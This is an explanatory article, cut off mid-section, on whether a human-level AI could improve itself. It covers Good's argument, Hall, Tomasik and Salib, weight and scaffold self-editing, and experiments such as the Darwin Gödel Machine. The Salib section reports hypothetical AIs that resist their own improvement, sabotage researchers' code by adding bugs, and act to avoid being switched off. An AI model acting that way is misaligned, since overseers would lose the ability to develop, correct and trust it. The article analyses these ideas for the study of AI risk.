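# Would a human-level AI be good at improving itself, and what would it need from human researchers?

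## What does it mean for an AI to improve itself?

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI makes a better version of itself, and each new version is better than the last at making the next one. The British statistician I. J. Good set out the idea around 1960, and many forecasts about AI still depend on it. These forecasts usually start with researchers building a human-level AI, meaning one that matches people across most intellectual work. That AI takes over AI research, meaning all the work of making better AI models. Progress then speeds up because the AI's work makes it better at research.

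Very few people know how to make a better AI, so a machine could match people in general and still be unable to take over that work. Whether a human-level AI could improve AI depends on which humans it is compared with and on what "improving itself" would involve.

### Good's argument

Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) gives the classic version. It takes only a few lines, which come apart into four steps:

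1. An "ultraintelligent" machine is one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. Those machines could do the same in turn, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

Step 2 is the premise at issue. It follows from Good's definition of his machine as better than the best people at everything. A human-level AI, however, could match people at most intellectual work and still fail at the kind that step 2 requires. Yet later versions of the argument often start with human-level AI. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), for example, describe a chain of events in which human-level AI leads "fairly rapidly" to systems far beyond humanity as a whole.

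Good thought it fairly probable that anyone who could build a machine of ordinary human ability could build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost, but he offered no real support for the figure. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, had already imagined a similar progression, from a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard to one like a human baby, and then, for slightly more money, to a "baby Newton". People would educate this last machine and teach it how it was built before asking it to design a better one, so the designer he imagined had exceptional ability as well as specific training. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, asked only for a machine that was "good enough", which leaves open how capable the designer must be.

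The philosopher David Chalmers later spelled out the hidden steps in *The Singularity* (2010), which uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human and "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human. His argument for getting from AI to AI+ is that people will probably build AI by a method they can extend, for instance by improving the learning algorithm or training for longer. Human engineers can do all of that, so the AI does not have to improve anything until AI+ exists.

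The rest of Chalmers's argument relies on his "proportionality thesis", that more intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He lists several ways it could fail. Returns might diminish, so that a 10% gain in intelligence leads to a 5% gain in the next generation and 2.5% in the one after. Or intelligence might not correlate with design ability. Chalmers doubts that these problems are fatal, and points out that the gap in design ability between Alan Turing and an average human was enough to separate designing a computer from designing nothing important. This is decent evidence that small differences in design ability matter a lot, but it is also a reason to expect that an AI at the level of an average human would design nothing important.

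Chalmers also shows that the argument does not depend on the concept of intelligence. It needs only some ability that people can build into a machine at a higher level than their own, and that makes a system better at creating systems with even more of it. Programming ability is one of his candidates. In principle, a system with the right ability could start the process while far below human level in everything else, though he thinks it unclear whether such systems will exist.

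A machine that can do AI research does not guarantee an intelligence explosion. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) objects to Good's "unquestionably" because new ideas may get harder to find, or another input, such as computing power or data, may run short.

### Human-level compared with whom?

If "human-level" means as capable as a typical person, as it does for Chalmers, then a human-level AI would not be good at improving itself, or at least not yet. Most adults could not improve a modern language model if given one.

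Human-level AIs might learn to do AI research. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer K. Eric Drexler (2019) observes that people call a child intelligent for being able to learn and an expert intelligent for being able to perform. The two abilities go together in people, but AI developers routinely separate them. An AI with an ordinary person's capacity to learn could study AI research for the equivalent of decades of human time, and its developers could then copy the result as often as they liked. This would produce good AI researchers if ordinary learning capacity and a lot of study are enough to make one, which is far from certain.

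A typical professional is a higher bar. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Artificial intelligence*, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom coined "high-level machine intelligence" for a system that equals or beats a typical human in most professions. AI research might not be one of those professions. *When AI builds itself*, an essay from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes how employees' work changes as they advance. New employees carry out tasks that someone else has specified, such as fixing a broken export button. With experience, they are given a goal and work out the method themselves. The most senior people decide which problems are worth working on. An AI as good as an ordinary employee of an AI company would be at the middle level, where it would speed up AI research a good deal, but under someone else's direction.

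If "human-level" means as good as the best AI researchers, then the AI could improve itself almost by definition, because those researchers can improve AI. The only doubts are about how fast it could do so and for how long. But such a machine is much harder to build. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* notes that artificial general intelligence, as people now often define it, requires more than any single human can do. It is closer to the combined abilities of a large group of top experts. Good's step 2 is safe if we start from a system like that, but the difficulty then moves to building the system in the first place.

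Cost matters as well. AI Impacts (2014), a research project on the future of AI, asks whether a system that reproduces human behaviour for ten billion dollars a year should count as human-level. It might for most philosophical purposes, but it would be close to useless for speeding up AI research, since a company could hire a great many people for the same money.

Another problem with all of these yardsticks is that AI does not develop like a person. Grace (2015) points out in *At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI* that if an AI's skills grow at different rates, it will be far past human level in many of them by the time it reaches human level in the last. A human-level AI built in 2015 would already have been much better than people at arithmetic. So an AI may never be level with people in every skill at the same time, and the useful question is which AI research skills it has.

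### Three routes to self-modification

Self-modification can mean changing the model's weights, changing the software around the model, or doing the research that produces its successor. These three tasks require quite different knowledge.

A language model consists mostly of billions of numbers called weights. An algorithm called gradient descent normally sets them by nudging each one in the direction that reduces the model's errors. In *Recursive Self-Editing*, Zhang and Li (2026) had a 27-billion-parameter model change its own weights without gradient descent. The model answered 500 maths problems, compared its internal activity on the ones it got right and the ones it got wrong, and wrote a program that made a small change to the weights. It made eight attempts per generation. A grading program then tested each edit on 500 problems that the model could not see, and the best edit became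 permanent if it raised the score. The edited model then wrote the next edit.

After five generations, accuracy on a separate set of test problems had risen from 76.30% to 77.75%, or about seven more problems out of 500. The successive gains on the hidden grading problems were 1.2, 0.5, 0.1, 0.7 and 0 percentage points. So a model can make useful changes to its own weights, but these models showed no sign of getting better at it as they went. Zhang and Li also gave them a lot of help, supplying the editing tools and suggesting a typical edit in the instructions. To go much further this way, an AI would have to know what particular weights do, and human researchers don't know much about that.

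Rewriting the scaffold is more ordinary work. A scaffold, or harness, is the software that gives a model its tools, memory and instructions and controls when it stops. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, calls this the most concrete form of an agent rewriting itself, because anyone, including the agent, can read and edit a scaffold. The AI needs to be a competent programmer and to understand where it tends to go wrong, but it doesn't need to know how the model inside works. Systems that rewrite their own scaffolds already exist, and they do best on tasks where a program can score the result.

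*Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) argues that a new scaffold can widen the range of things a fixed model can do, but that the frozen weights plausibly set a limit eventually. Some systems therefore change both the scaffold and the weights. *SIA* (2026), for example, treats scaffold edits and weight updates as two separate ways to improve the system.

Most forecasts are about the remaining route, in which an AI does the research that trains its successor. Training produces a new model and leaves the old one unchanged, so strictly speaking the AI doesn't modify itself. The AI needs to know what human researchers know about how training works, which changes are likely to help, and how to tell whether they did. It doesn't need to understand its own weights, since researchers make better models every year without understanding the weights of the old ones.

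People use "recursive self-improvement" for very different degrees of AI involvement in building AI. The programmer Simon Willison applies it to AI systems that help train their successors, and in that sense it is already happening (Willison (2026) collects examples). *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) applies it to any system that takes part in modifying itself, keeps the changes and uses the revised version afterwards. Anthropic reserves the term for an AI that designs and develops its successor with full autonomy, and said in mid-2026 that it had not reached that point. Its co-founder Jack Clark put the chance of a model fully training its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). The process is recursive if each version is better than the last at making the next, and the AI's degree of autonomy does not determine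 whether that is so.

### How a company makes a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable models of its time. Companies differ in the details, and the stages overlap, but the work looks roughly like this:

- Ideas. Someone proposes a change to the model's design, its learning algorithm, its data or the tasks it practises on. Good ideas add up: Cunningham and colleagues report that algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.
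- Small experiments. Full-size training runs are very expensive, so researchers try ideas on small models first and judge whether the result will hold at scale. Companies often spend a large part of their computing power on this.
- Pretraining. A large model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing and code, and picks up most of its general knowledge on the way.
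- Post-training. Further training, on worked examples, ratings and tasks with checkable answers, turns the text predictor into a useful assistant or agent.
- Evaluation. Staff test what the model can do and how safely it behaves, and the results feed the next round of ideas.
- Infrastructure. All of this runs on clusters of specialised chips, and someone has to write and repair the software that keeps them busy. Anthropic trains and serves Claude on four different families of chips.

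Anthropic divides the work into engineering and research. Engineering covers writing code, setting up infrastructure and overseeing training. Research covers deciding what experiments to run, interpreting the results and choosing what to try next. Most stages involve some of both.

No single system has to do everything on the list. Drexler argued in 2019 that AI research consists of many loosely coupled tasks, such as developing training algorithms, building benchmarks and designing chips, none of which requires competence at everything. Separate AI services could each take over a task, and AI technology as a whole would improve recursively without any agent modifying itself. The system that builds a new capability need not be the one that gains it. Drexler also saw no gain in combining all the tasks in one self-improving agent, because grouping tasks does not make them simpler. *How Could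 AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly argues that a research arrangement of AI agents, humans, automated evaluators and computing infrastructure can improve recursively even if no AI in it ever rewrites itself.

On this view, AI could speed up its own development without reaching human level. A collection of narrower systems might be enough, provided they cover the right tasks. Drexler's picture has been fairly accurate in one respect, since the AI systems used in the labs mostly help to build the next model and do not rewrite themselves. It was less accurate about specialisation, because by 2026 the same general-purpose agents were writing code, running experiments and delegating work to other agents.

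The weak point is probably the phrase "loosely coupled". Writing faster code is easy to separate from the other work, but deciding what to try next is harder to separate because a change to the data can alter which design works best, and a flawed test can make either look good. Somebody has to keep track of how the pieces affect one another, and in Anthropic's account people still chose the goals in mid-2026. Good expected such an interim. He wrote that until an ultraintelligent machine existed, people and machines working closely together would probably do the best intellectual work, with the machine ahead in speed and accuracy and the person ahead in imagination. He added that much of what takes imagination in an amateur chess player is routine for a master.

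## Why might improving a sophisticated AI take rare abilities?

An AI that matched a typical person would at first lack the skill to improve itself, because very few people have it. Sceptics think the skill would be hard to acquire for other reasons too, such as the complexity of AI systems and the danger that an altered AI would end up with different goals. The usual reply is that software is fast and easy to copy, so an AI could make up for a lack of talent with an enormous amount of work.

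### Few people can do it

Salib (2024) says in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that most people can follow the argument that advanced AI might be dangerous, but only "a small handful" can improve AI beyond the state of the art. People who expect an intelligence explosion mostly accept that improving AI takes this much ability. In *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, Loosemore and Goertzel (2011) say the AI must absolutely be clever enough to understand its own design. Not every human could do that kind of work, so an AI that was only good enough to be "a general household factotum" might not be able to either. If AI got no better than that, progress would continue at its usual pace, because human thinking would still limit it.

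An AI at the level of a typical person would fall short of the starting point in three accounts of an intelligence explosion. Loosemore and Goertzel's explosion starts when a well-qualified AI joins an AI laboratory, where it has to compete with the best human minds, so by "human-level" they mean the level of a leading expert. Salamon (2011) sets a higher threshold, with a feedback loop that may begin once an AI is better at AI design than the whole team of programmers that built it. The Future of Life Institute's more recent *Are we close to an intelligence explosion* starts from a model that outperforms a company's top researchers and engineers at improving AI.

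Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, estimates that a research scientist needs an IQ of about 140, and notes that roughly 1% of people become scientists or engineers. The average human mind might therefore be just below the level at which a mind can keep improving itself without limit. If so, a sped-up AI with an IQ of 100 would get a lot of work done, but one with an IQ of 140 or 200 might improve itself without limit. Similarly, he argues that chimpanzees would never build an AI as clever as a chimpanzee, however long they worked at it. The figures are very loose, and Hall himself notes that IQ tests don't measure the ability to innovate, but he raises the right question, which is whether a large amount of ordinary thinking can add up to the rarer kind.

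Hall concluded that feedback could not gain much momentum until there was a community of AIs at the level of research scientists. In a post for the Foresight Institute, he described human ability as a wide range, from that of a robot housemaid to that of an AI researcher, and guessed that AI would take one or two decades to cross it. He expected the first human-level AIs to be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers".

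That forecast got the order wrong, since AI agents were writing code and running experiments at AI companies by 2026. The mistake matters for the whole argument because Hall assumed that machines would acquire skills roughly in order of how difficult people find them. The number of people who can do something is a poor guide to how hard it is for a machine. Few people can play chess at grandmaster level, yet computers managed it long before they could tidy a kitchen. AI research, or parts of it, might be like chess in this respect.

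The other reply is that a rare skill only has to appear once if it can be copied. Loosemore and Goertzel write that human geniuses have to be "rebuilt from scratch every generation", whereas an AI that became a world expert could be copied to create a community of experts immediately. Tyler makes the same point in *How Quickly Will Machine Intelligence Take Off?* against Hall, who had written that the first AI computer scientist would only add one more scientist to the field. Muehlhauser and Salamon also list copying as an advantage of digital minds.

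This seems right, and it means that the scarcity of good AI researchers would stop mattering soon after somebody built the first artificial one. Loosemore and Goertzel accept, though, that the copying would start slowly if each copy needed a supercomputer. Copying also doesn't help anyone build the first artificial researcher. A million copies of a system that can't judge research ideas would be no better at judging them, though their numbers might let them find good ideas in some other way.

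### Improving something as clever as yourself

A common argument for an intelligence explosion uses two simple equations. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, Tomasik sets them out to criticise them. Let I be the intelligence of AI systems and t the time in years.

- While humans build the AIs, dI/dt = c. Human engineering ability is roughly constant, so AI improves by the same amount every year and its level follows a straight line.
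- Once AIs design themselves, dI/dt = kI. The cleverer the AI is, the faster it improves, so its level grows exponentially.

Tomasik asks what is so special about the moment when AIs take over the work of improving AI from humans, which looks decisive because an exponential curve always overtakes a straight line in the end. Humans can already read the source code of AI systems and work on improving it, and when he wrote, mostly in 2014, those systems were far simpler and less intelligent than the people working on them. He thinks it is usually easier to improve something much less clever than yourself than something equally clever, so if anything AI should already have been improving explosively. When AIs take over, they will have to improve themselves without a more intelligent system to copy. He compares this with business, where a company that is catching up knows what to aim for and can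 take its rival's products apart, while the market leader has to work out what comes next.

Tomasik adds that the constants matter, because steady human progress could outpace slow exponential growth for a long time. In an invented example, AI starts at a level of 100. Human researchers add 10 points a year, while an AI working alone grows by 2% a year, compounded continuously.

| Years after the start | Level with human researchers | Level with the AI alone | AI's yearly gain at that point |
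|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 2 |
| 40 | 500 | 223 | 4.5 |
| 80 | 900 | 495 | 9.9 |
| 133 | 1,430 | 1,430 | 28.6 |

The AI's yearly gain is 2e^(0.02t), which reaches 10 after about 80 years. By then the human-driven path is more than 400 points ahead, and the AI catches up in about year 133. So an AI that improves itself, and gets better at doing so, can still be a worse choice than human researchers for more than a century.

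This example is not a forecast, and its result depends heavily on the growth rate. At 5% a year, the AI's yearly gain matches the humans' after 14 years, and its level overtakes theirs after 25. At 10%, its yearly gain matches theirs at the start and it pulls ahead immediately. The example also assumes that the humans stop work when the AI starts, but a sensible company would keep them working. If both work on the same system and their contributions add, progress starts at 12 points a year and accelerates. The example does show that we learn little from knowing that an AI can improve itself until we know how well it does so.

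Tomasik's claim that equals are harder to improve is weaker than it looks. The programmers who built the best chess programs kept improving them despite being much worse at chess than the programs. They could do this without understanding the winning moves, because they knew how to build a system that would find them and how to tell whether a new version won more games. Designers are limited by their skill at design, which can be quite separate from the abilities of what they design. Tomasik's claim would be stronger for qualities that are hard to measure, such as judgement, because people can't easily check whether a system has better judgement than they do.

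He also doubts that improvement stays proportional to intelligence, since the problems might get harder as the systems get smarter. The economist Robin Hanson, whom Tomasik quotes, gives computer chips as an example. For decades, better computers made engineers much more effective, but chips didn't improve any faster because designing them also got harder. Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, likewise argues that the case for an intelligence explosion depends on implausible assumptions about growth. On the other side, *Superintelligence 6*, a summary of a chapter by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, describes a "crossover" after which the AI does most of the work of improving itself. Bostrom expects that effort to grow just as further improvement becomes easier. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) also argues, from data on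 past progress, that feedback could overcome diminishing returns.

Speed is probably a better reply than the equations. In the example above, an AI that did the same quality of research ten times as fast would grow at 20% a year and start at twice the human pace. Hall imagined hardware that ran a human-level AI at a thousand times human speed, so that the AI would read a book in a second and finish a human lifetime's intellectual work in a couple of weeks. He also noted that a person needs about a decade to become expert in a field. At that speed, a decade of learning would take less than four days.

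Tomasik accepts that speed and copying are perhaps the strongest arguments for a takeoff that looks rapid to people. But he adds that other groups would have fast AIs too, and that, as Hanson argues, faster minds might raise output once without permanently raising its growth rate. Speed also helps only with thinking. An AI that needs the results of a month-long training run still has to wait a month, as a human researcher would.

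### One big insight or many small ones

If making AI smarter depended on a single brilliant idea, one exceptional mind might be enough. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) quotes a scenario that Hanson criticises, in which a small team with tiny resources finds one big innovation in its AI's architecture, and the team and its AI quickly pull ahead of everyone else. Whether something like this could happen was a central question in Hanson's 2008 debate about the intelligence explosion with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who thought it could.

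Hanson's scepticism came partly from experience. In nine years as an AI researcher, he never saw the choice between reasonable architectures make a huge difference. He thought that getting many details right mattered much more in most big systems, and that a project would have to be much better at hundreds of specific kinds of learning to be much better at learning in general. The researcher Anders Sandberg similarly argues that nobody can keep up with all knowledge as it grows, so a project needs specialists in many areas, and a group too small to have all the necessary know-how cannot get far ahead.

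Tomasik, who quotes both of them, adds that even neural networks were developed in stages over many years. He also cites Fred Brooks, who argued in "No Silver Bullet" that no single development would make software work ten times more productive within a decade. Progress since then has been very fast, but it could have come from many moderate improvements rather than a single breakthrough.

So improving AI takes more kinds of expertise than any one person has. But this counts against the idea that AI research depends on rare genius. If progress comes from thousands of details, each one may need only a competent specialist, and copying an AI is a good way to get many of those. Sandberg's minimum group size also isn't much of a problem for an AI, because its copies could each study a different speciality, and a single language model already knows something about more fields than any person does.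 Loosemore and Goertzel think an AI would also find complicated software easier to work with than human programmers do, because it could connect directly to programming tools and to systems that formally check whether code is correct.

Copies of one AI may also lack the variety of biases that helps science progress, a problem Hall came close to identifying. Every learner has biases about what to look for, which speed up learning in some directions and prevent it in others. Hall thought that individuals often get these biases wrong and become set in their ways. Science progresses anyway because its members have different biases, and occasionally a maverick turns out to be right, as Alfred Wegener was about continental drift. A thousand copies of one AI have the same training and probably many of the same blind spots, so they may be much less useful than a thousand different researchers. Developers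 could vary the copies' instructions or training, but they would need to know what kind of variety helps.

Coordination also takes effort, so each additional worker adds less to a human engineering project. Computers may divide work more efficiently, but Tomasik expects some overhead to remain. Someone also has to decide which of the thousands of possible details are worth working on, and that could take rare ability even if fixing any particular detail is routine.

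### Why wouldn't a young AI specialise?

Stories about a fast takeoff often begin with an AI that is already superhuman. Good's machine is better than everyone at everything, and Salamon's has overtaken the team that built it. A new AI as capable as one good professional would be in a much weaker position, and Hall thought it would have better things to do than improve itself.

Hall argues that an AI would have to support itself economically, so it could spend only a small part of its resources on self-improvement. If it isn't an expert in hardware, it should do whatever it does best, perhaps writing software, and trade for better hardware. Hall's 2008 paper "Engineering Utopia", as quoted by Tyler, uses the chip maker Intel as an example. The AI might get better at making chips, but so would Intel, and buying them would always be the better deal. Tomasik considers a broader version of this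 argument one of the more convincing ones against a sudden takeoff. To become a world power by improving itself, an AI would have to outpace an economy of seven billion people, with all their natural resources and capital. It would do better to specialise and sell its services, as ambitious people generally do.

Tyler is not persuaded, because a very capable AI might have a large income, and even a small fraction of that would be a huge research budget. He agrees that the AI would start by trading for its chips, but he thinks it might develop its own if regulators blocked a partnership or the supplier was too slow, and eventually overtake the supplier. This reply has the problem Hall complained about, since an AI that can design better chips than Intel is already far beyond the level of one good professional.

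A better reply is that Hall was picturing an independent AI supporting itself in the market. The systems that matter for self-improvement belong to AI companies, which buy the chips and pay for the electricity. The Future of Life Institute points out that such a company would have a very strong incentive to automate its own research. So an AI can follow Hall's advice to specialise in what it does best and leave the hardware to others, and still spend all its time on AI research. Tyler suggests that companies such as Google are already self-improving systems made of people and machines, in which machines gradually take over more of the work. Hall's argument is a good reason to doubt that a single AI working alone will improve faster than the rest of the world, but it has much less to do with whether an AI inside a laboratory could be good at making its successor.

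### No readable design

An AI might seem to have a great advantage over human researchers because it is the thing they are trying to understand. Loosemore and Goertzel wrote in 2011, when it was natural to imagine an advanced AI as a program whose design somebody had written down. Such an AI, with enough general intelligence, could read its own design, understand it and think of improvements.

A modern language model doesn't have a design of that sort. People write the code that trains it, but nobody chooses the weights that training produces. Salib describes what such a network has learned as spread chaotically across its parameters, which makes it very hard to read. Interpretability research, the study of what goes on inside these networks, has advanced since 2024, but nobody can read a large model the way a programmer reads code. The model itself has no obvious advantage in understanding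 its own weights, just as having a brain doesn't make someone a neuroscientist. To learn how its weights work, it would have to run experiments on them, as human researchers do.

This is a serious obstacle to an AI that edits its own weights, but a much smaller one to an AI that trains a successor, because the training code and research papers are readable. "Understanding its own design" can therefore mean two things. The AI would have to understand how training works, which takes expertise that some people have. Understanding the trained network would also be useful, but nobody has needed it so far.

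Trial and error can also partly replace understanding. Muehlhauser and Salamon list editability as another advantage of digital minds, since developers can alter software with a precision and repeatability impossible in a living brain. An AI could copy itself, change something in the copy, test the result and discard it if it was worse. Yudkowsky often cites natural selection, which produced human intelligence without any understanding. Hall also uses evolution to argue for open-ended improvement. As organisms became more complicated, the number of possible changes grew enormously, so a blind search should have stalled at single-celled life. It didn't, which suggests there are ways to keep such a search manageable that AI researchers might be able to find.

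Programs that tried to improve themselves have a discouraging record. The best known were AM and Eurisko, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat built in the 1970s and 1980s. They came closer to open-ended learning than anything else of their time, but stalled after a promising start. Hall reports that this happened often enough for some researchers to call unlimited self-improvement "the bootstrap fallacy". He thought the evidence at the time supported them, but only about the systems people had built. The weight-editing model from Zhang and Li's experiment fits the same pattern, since its gains were small and did not accelerate.

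Evolution also had billions of years and a very reliable test, since an organism either reproduced or it didn't. An AI that relies on trial and error needs trials that are quick and inexpensive, with results that are easy to judge. Under those conditions, a system with little insight and a lot of computing power may do very well. For example, timing a piece of code to see whether a change made it faster takes seconds. But testing a new way to train a frontier model can be very expensive, and the researchers may still disagree about whether it worked.

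Loosemore and Goertzel also suggest that an AI unable to improve its software could move to faster hardware instead. They would count a thousandfold increase in speed alone as an intelligence explosion. But somebody has to design and manufacture that hardware, which also takes rare skill.

### Keeping the same goals

An AI that redesigns itself has to avoid changing its goals. Giving an AI the goals its maker intends is called alignment, and nobody knows how to do it reliably. If an AI needs to be good at alignment before it can safely improve itself, it needs an ability that even the best human researchers lack.

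Salib argues that many capable AIs would therefore decline to improve themselves. The standard argument for AI risk is that a more capable system with different goals might destroy its maker in pursuing them. That should worry an AI that is thinking of building a more capable AI just as much as it worries people. (Salib uses words like "fear" and "want" as shorthand for how a goal-seeking system would act, and doesn't assume that it has feelings.)

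It might seem that an AI could simply copy its goals into the new version. Salib goes through several ways of doing this, using the standard example of an AI that makes paper clips:

- It could give its successor the same scoring rule that its own developers used in training. But if the rule rewards each system only for the paper clips it makes itself, the two become competitors for metal, and the new one is better at competing.
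- It could have both systems share a single score. The trouble is that a trained system often learns a goal that merely went along with the score during training, a failure called goal misgeneralisation. In one real experiment, an AI earned rewards for opening chests, and there were always more chests than keys. When researchers then gave it more keys than chests, it went on collecting keys it had no use for. In the same way, the first paper clip AI might have come to care about bending metal, while its successor discovers that casting works better and comes to care about that. The successor makes more paper clips, but by the first AI's standards it is a failure.
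- It could try to pass on the goals it actually has. It would first have to find them among its own weights, which is the same interpretability problem that human researchers have.
- It could make exact copies and change nothing. If its goal refers to itself, as in "maximise the metal that I bend", then each copy has a different goal and is another rival.

What happens next depends on the order in which AIs acquire three abilities: improving themselves, recognising the danger, and aligning an improved version. Salib considers all six orders.

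| Order in which the abilities arrive | What the AI does | Danger to people |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement, recognition, alignment | Improves at first, then pauses to solve alignment | Moderate |
| Improvement, alignment, recognition | Improves as far as it can | High |
| Recognition, improvement, alignment | Waits until it has solved the other two | Low |
| Recognition, alignment, improvement | Waits until it has solved the other two | Low |
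| Alignment, recognition, improvement | Improves as soon as it is able to | High |
| Alignment, improvement, recognition | Improves as soon as it is able to | High |

Salib thinks the third order is by far the most likely, because easier abilities usually come first. To recognise the danger, an AI has to know that it has goals and that a more capable system might have different ones. To improve itself, it needs that knowledge plus advanced skill in machine learning. Alignment is harder still, since there seem to be many ways to build a capable AI and only a few produce an aligned one. Salib therefore predicts that progress will plateau when AIs are roughly as capable as an average human, at least if the AIs can influence it. They might cooperate to stop people from building better ones, for instance by adding bugs to researchers' code.

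But many useful improvements pose little threat to an AI's goals. It could run on faster chips, use better tools, train narrow systems to help with particular tasks, or make temporary copies that delete themselves when the work is done. Salib accepts that better hardware is relatively low-risk, although he suspects that an AI running at enormous speed might develop different priorities. An AI could also change itself in small steps and keep backups. However, a version whose goals had already shifted would have no reason to restore the old one, so something else would have to check for such shifts.

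Salib's prediction about AI at the average human level is hard to reconcile with his estimate that only a handful of people can improve AI. An AI at that level would lack the skill to improve itself, whether or not it saw any danger. Its reluctance would matter only once it reached the level of a leading researcher. Even then it might not refuse, since many leading researchers understand the risks and carry on anyway. Salib blames the researchers' persistence on an arms race between companies and countries, and thinks AIs might coordinate better because there would be fewer of them and they might be able to inspect one another's code. But a capable AI would be in a race too. If it refused to work on a successor, people might build one without it and switch it off, so it might reasonably prefer a successor whose goals it had helped to shape.

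More fundamentally, his argument applies to an AI that pursues its own goals and decides for itself whether to improve. He leaves out systems that people use as tools for improving AI, though he calls them a serious danger. AI systems in 2026 are closer to such tools. They help build the next model because a company asks them to, and progress has not levelled off. Such an AI can be good at AI research without being able to preserve its own goals. The company has to make sure the next model has the right goals, and if it gets them wrong, the AI that did the research may be no better at noticing than the people who asked for it.

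## How well does AI improve AI when results can be scored automatically?

AI systems are already good at improving AI when a program can grade the result. They have rewritten their own scaffolds, made training code run dozens of times faster, and found training methods that beat the ideas of experienced researchers. Their results were much less impressive on a training program that people had already spent two years speeding up.

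### The propose-and-score loop

Most of these systems repeat four steps:

1. A language model proposes a change, usually by rewriting some code.
2. A computer runs the changed version.
3. A scoring program turns the result into a number, such as the running time or the share of test problems solved.
4. The system keeps the change if the score is good enough, and later proposals build on it.

The model doesn't have to be right very often. Suppose one proposal in 100 is a real improvement and the scorer never makes a mistake. The chance of finding at least one improvement in n independent attempts is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 63% after 100 attempts and 95% after 300. If each attempt takes a minute, 300 attempts take five hours.

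Scoring mistakes make real improvements much harder to identify. If about three of 300 attempted changes are real improvements and the scorer wrongly passes 5% of the rest, about 15 useless changes will pass too. Testing all 18 again would remove nearly all the useless ones, if there is enough time and compute to repeat the tests.

Automatic scoring also helps developers train the model that makes the proposals. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times, a scorer grades the attempts, and training adjusts the model's weights to make the successful approaches more likely. This method has produced much of the recent progress in coding and maths, where a program can check the answers. Reinforcement learning is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon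 Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article. The research group Epoch AI found that several measures of AI ability began to rise faster around when the first reasoning models appeared in 2024. It warns that the speed-up may not extend to tasks that are harder to check.

So a model gets more practice at automatically scored tasks during training, and can then make more attempts at them when someone uses it. This is probably the main reason AI is far above human level at some parts of a job and below it at others. It also helps explain why Hall was wrong to expect automation to reach truck drivers before programmers.

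### An agent that rewrites its own scaffold

In the 2000s, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a "Gödel machine", a program that would rewrite its own code whenever it could prove that the change would help. Such proofs are practically impossible for a real AI system. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with a test score.

The system starts with one simple coding agent, made up of a language model and tools for running commands and editing files. Each cycle begins when a selection program picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. The parent analyses the logs of its own attempts at a coding benchmark, proposes a feature that might have helped, and writes that feature into its own code to produce a new agent. The new agent first attempts 10 benchmark tasks to check that it can still edit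 code. If it passes, it attempts 50 more, and the most promising agents go on to a total of 200. Any agent that can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

The original agent could only view or replace a whole file, but one of its descendants could view particular lines and replace a particular piece of text. Other descendants made several attempts at each task and had a language model pick the best.

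On SWE-bench, a set of programming problems taken from real projects, the success rate rose from 20% to 50% over 80 cycles, which took about two weeks. On Polyglot, a benchmark that covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The measured gain was larger, from 14% to 38%, on the 50 Polyglot tasks that guided the search. We should expect this difference when a system tries many versions and keeps whichever happens to score best.

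Only the scaffold evolved. The language models never changed, and the agents couldn't edit the benchmark, the archive or the selection program.

Even so, the experiment gives some of the best evidence for real recursive self-improvement. Zhang and colleagues also ran a version in which the original agent wrote all the modifications. Its gains tapered off quickly, while the full system kept improving, so the modified agents seem to have been better than the original at making further modifications. They also tested a version without the archive, in which each agent could only build on the latest one. That version did worse too, because one bad change held back all the later agents. In the full run, two ancestors of the best agent had scored below their own parents.

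The starting agent was deliberately basic, though, and much of the improvement came from adding features that human programmers already knew were useful. The best agent roughly matched the leading open-source agent whose results the SWE-bench team had reproduced, but still trailed the best commercial systems.

The new scaffold also worked with other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a newer model than the one used in the search, the basic agent solved 19% of the SWE-bench tasks and the evolved agent 59.5%. With OpenAI's o3-mini, the figures were 23% and 33%. The improvements were therefore fairly general, but their size depended on the model, which the system could not change. Zhang and colleagues suggest letting future versions rewrite their own training code as well, which would be far more expensive.

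The system also relies on the assumption that an agent that solves more coding problems is better at modifying itself. The assumption is reasonable here because modifying a scaffold is a coding problem. It would be much less reasonable to assume this of an agent that improved at, say, answering medical questions.

Later systems have changed parts of the design. The Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by how well all of an agent's descendants perform, because the agent with the best score doesn't always produce the best descendants. Live-SWE-Agent rewrites its tools while working on a problem. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes both. Another successor, Hyperagents, can also edit the procedure it uses to modify itself, and *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that it made gains in several domains.

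### Searching for better programs

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, uses a similar loop to improve other programs rather than its own code. Suppose an engineer wants a faster kernel, a small program that does one of the core calculations on an AI chip. The engineer describes the problem, supplies a slow but working kernel, and writes an evaluator that checks whether a new kernel gives correct answers and measures its speed.

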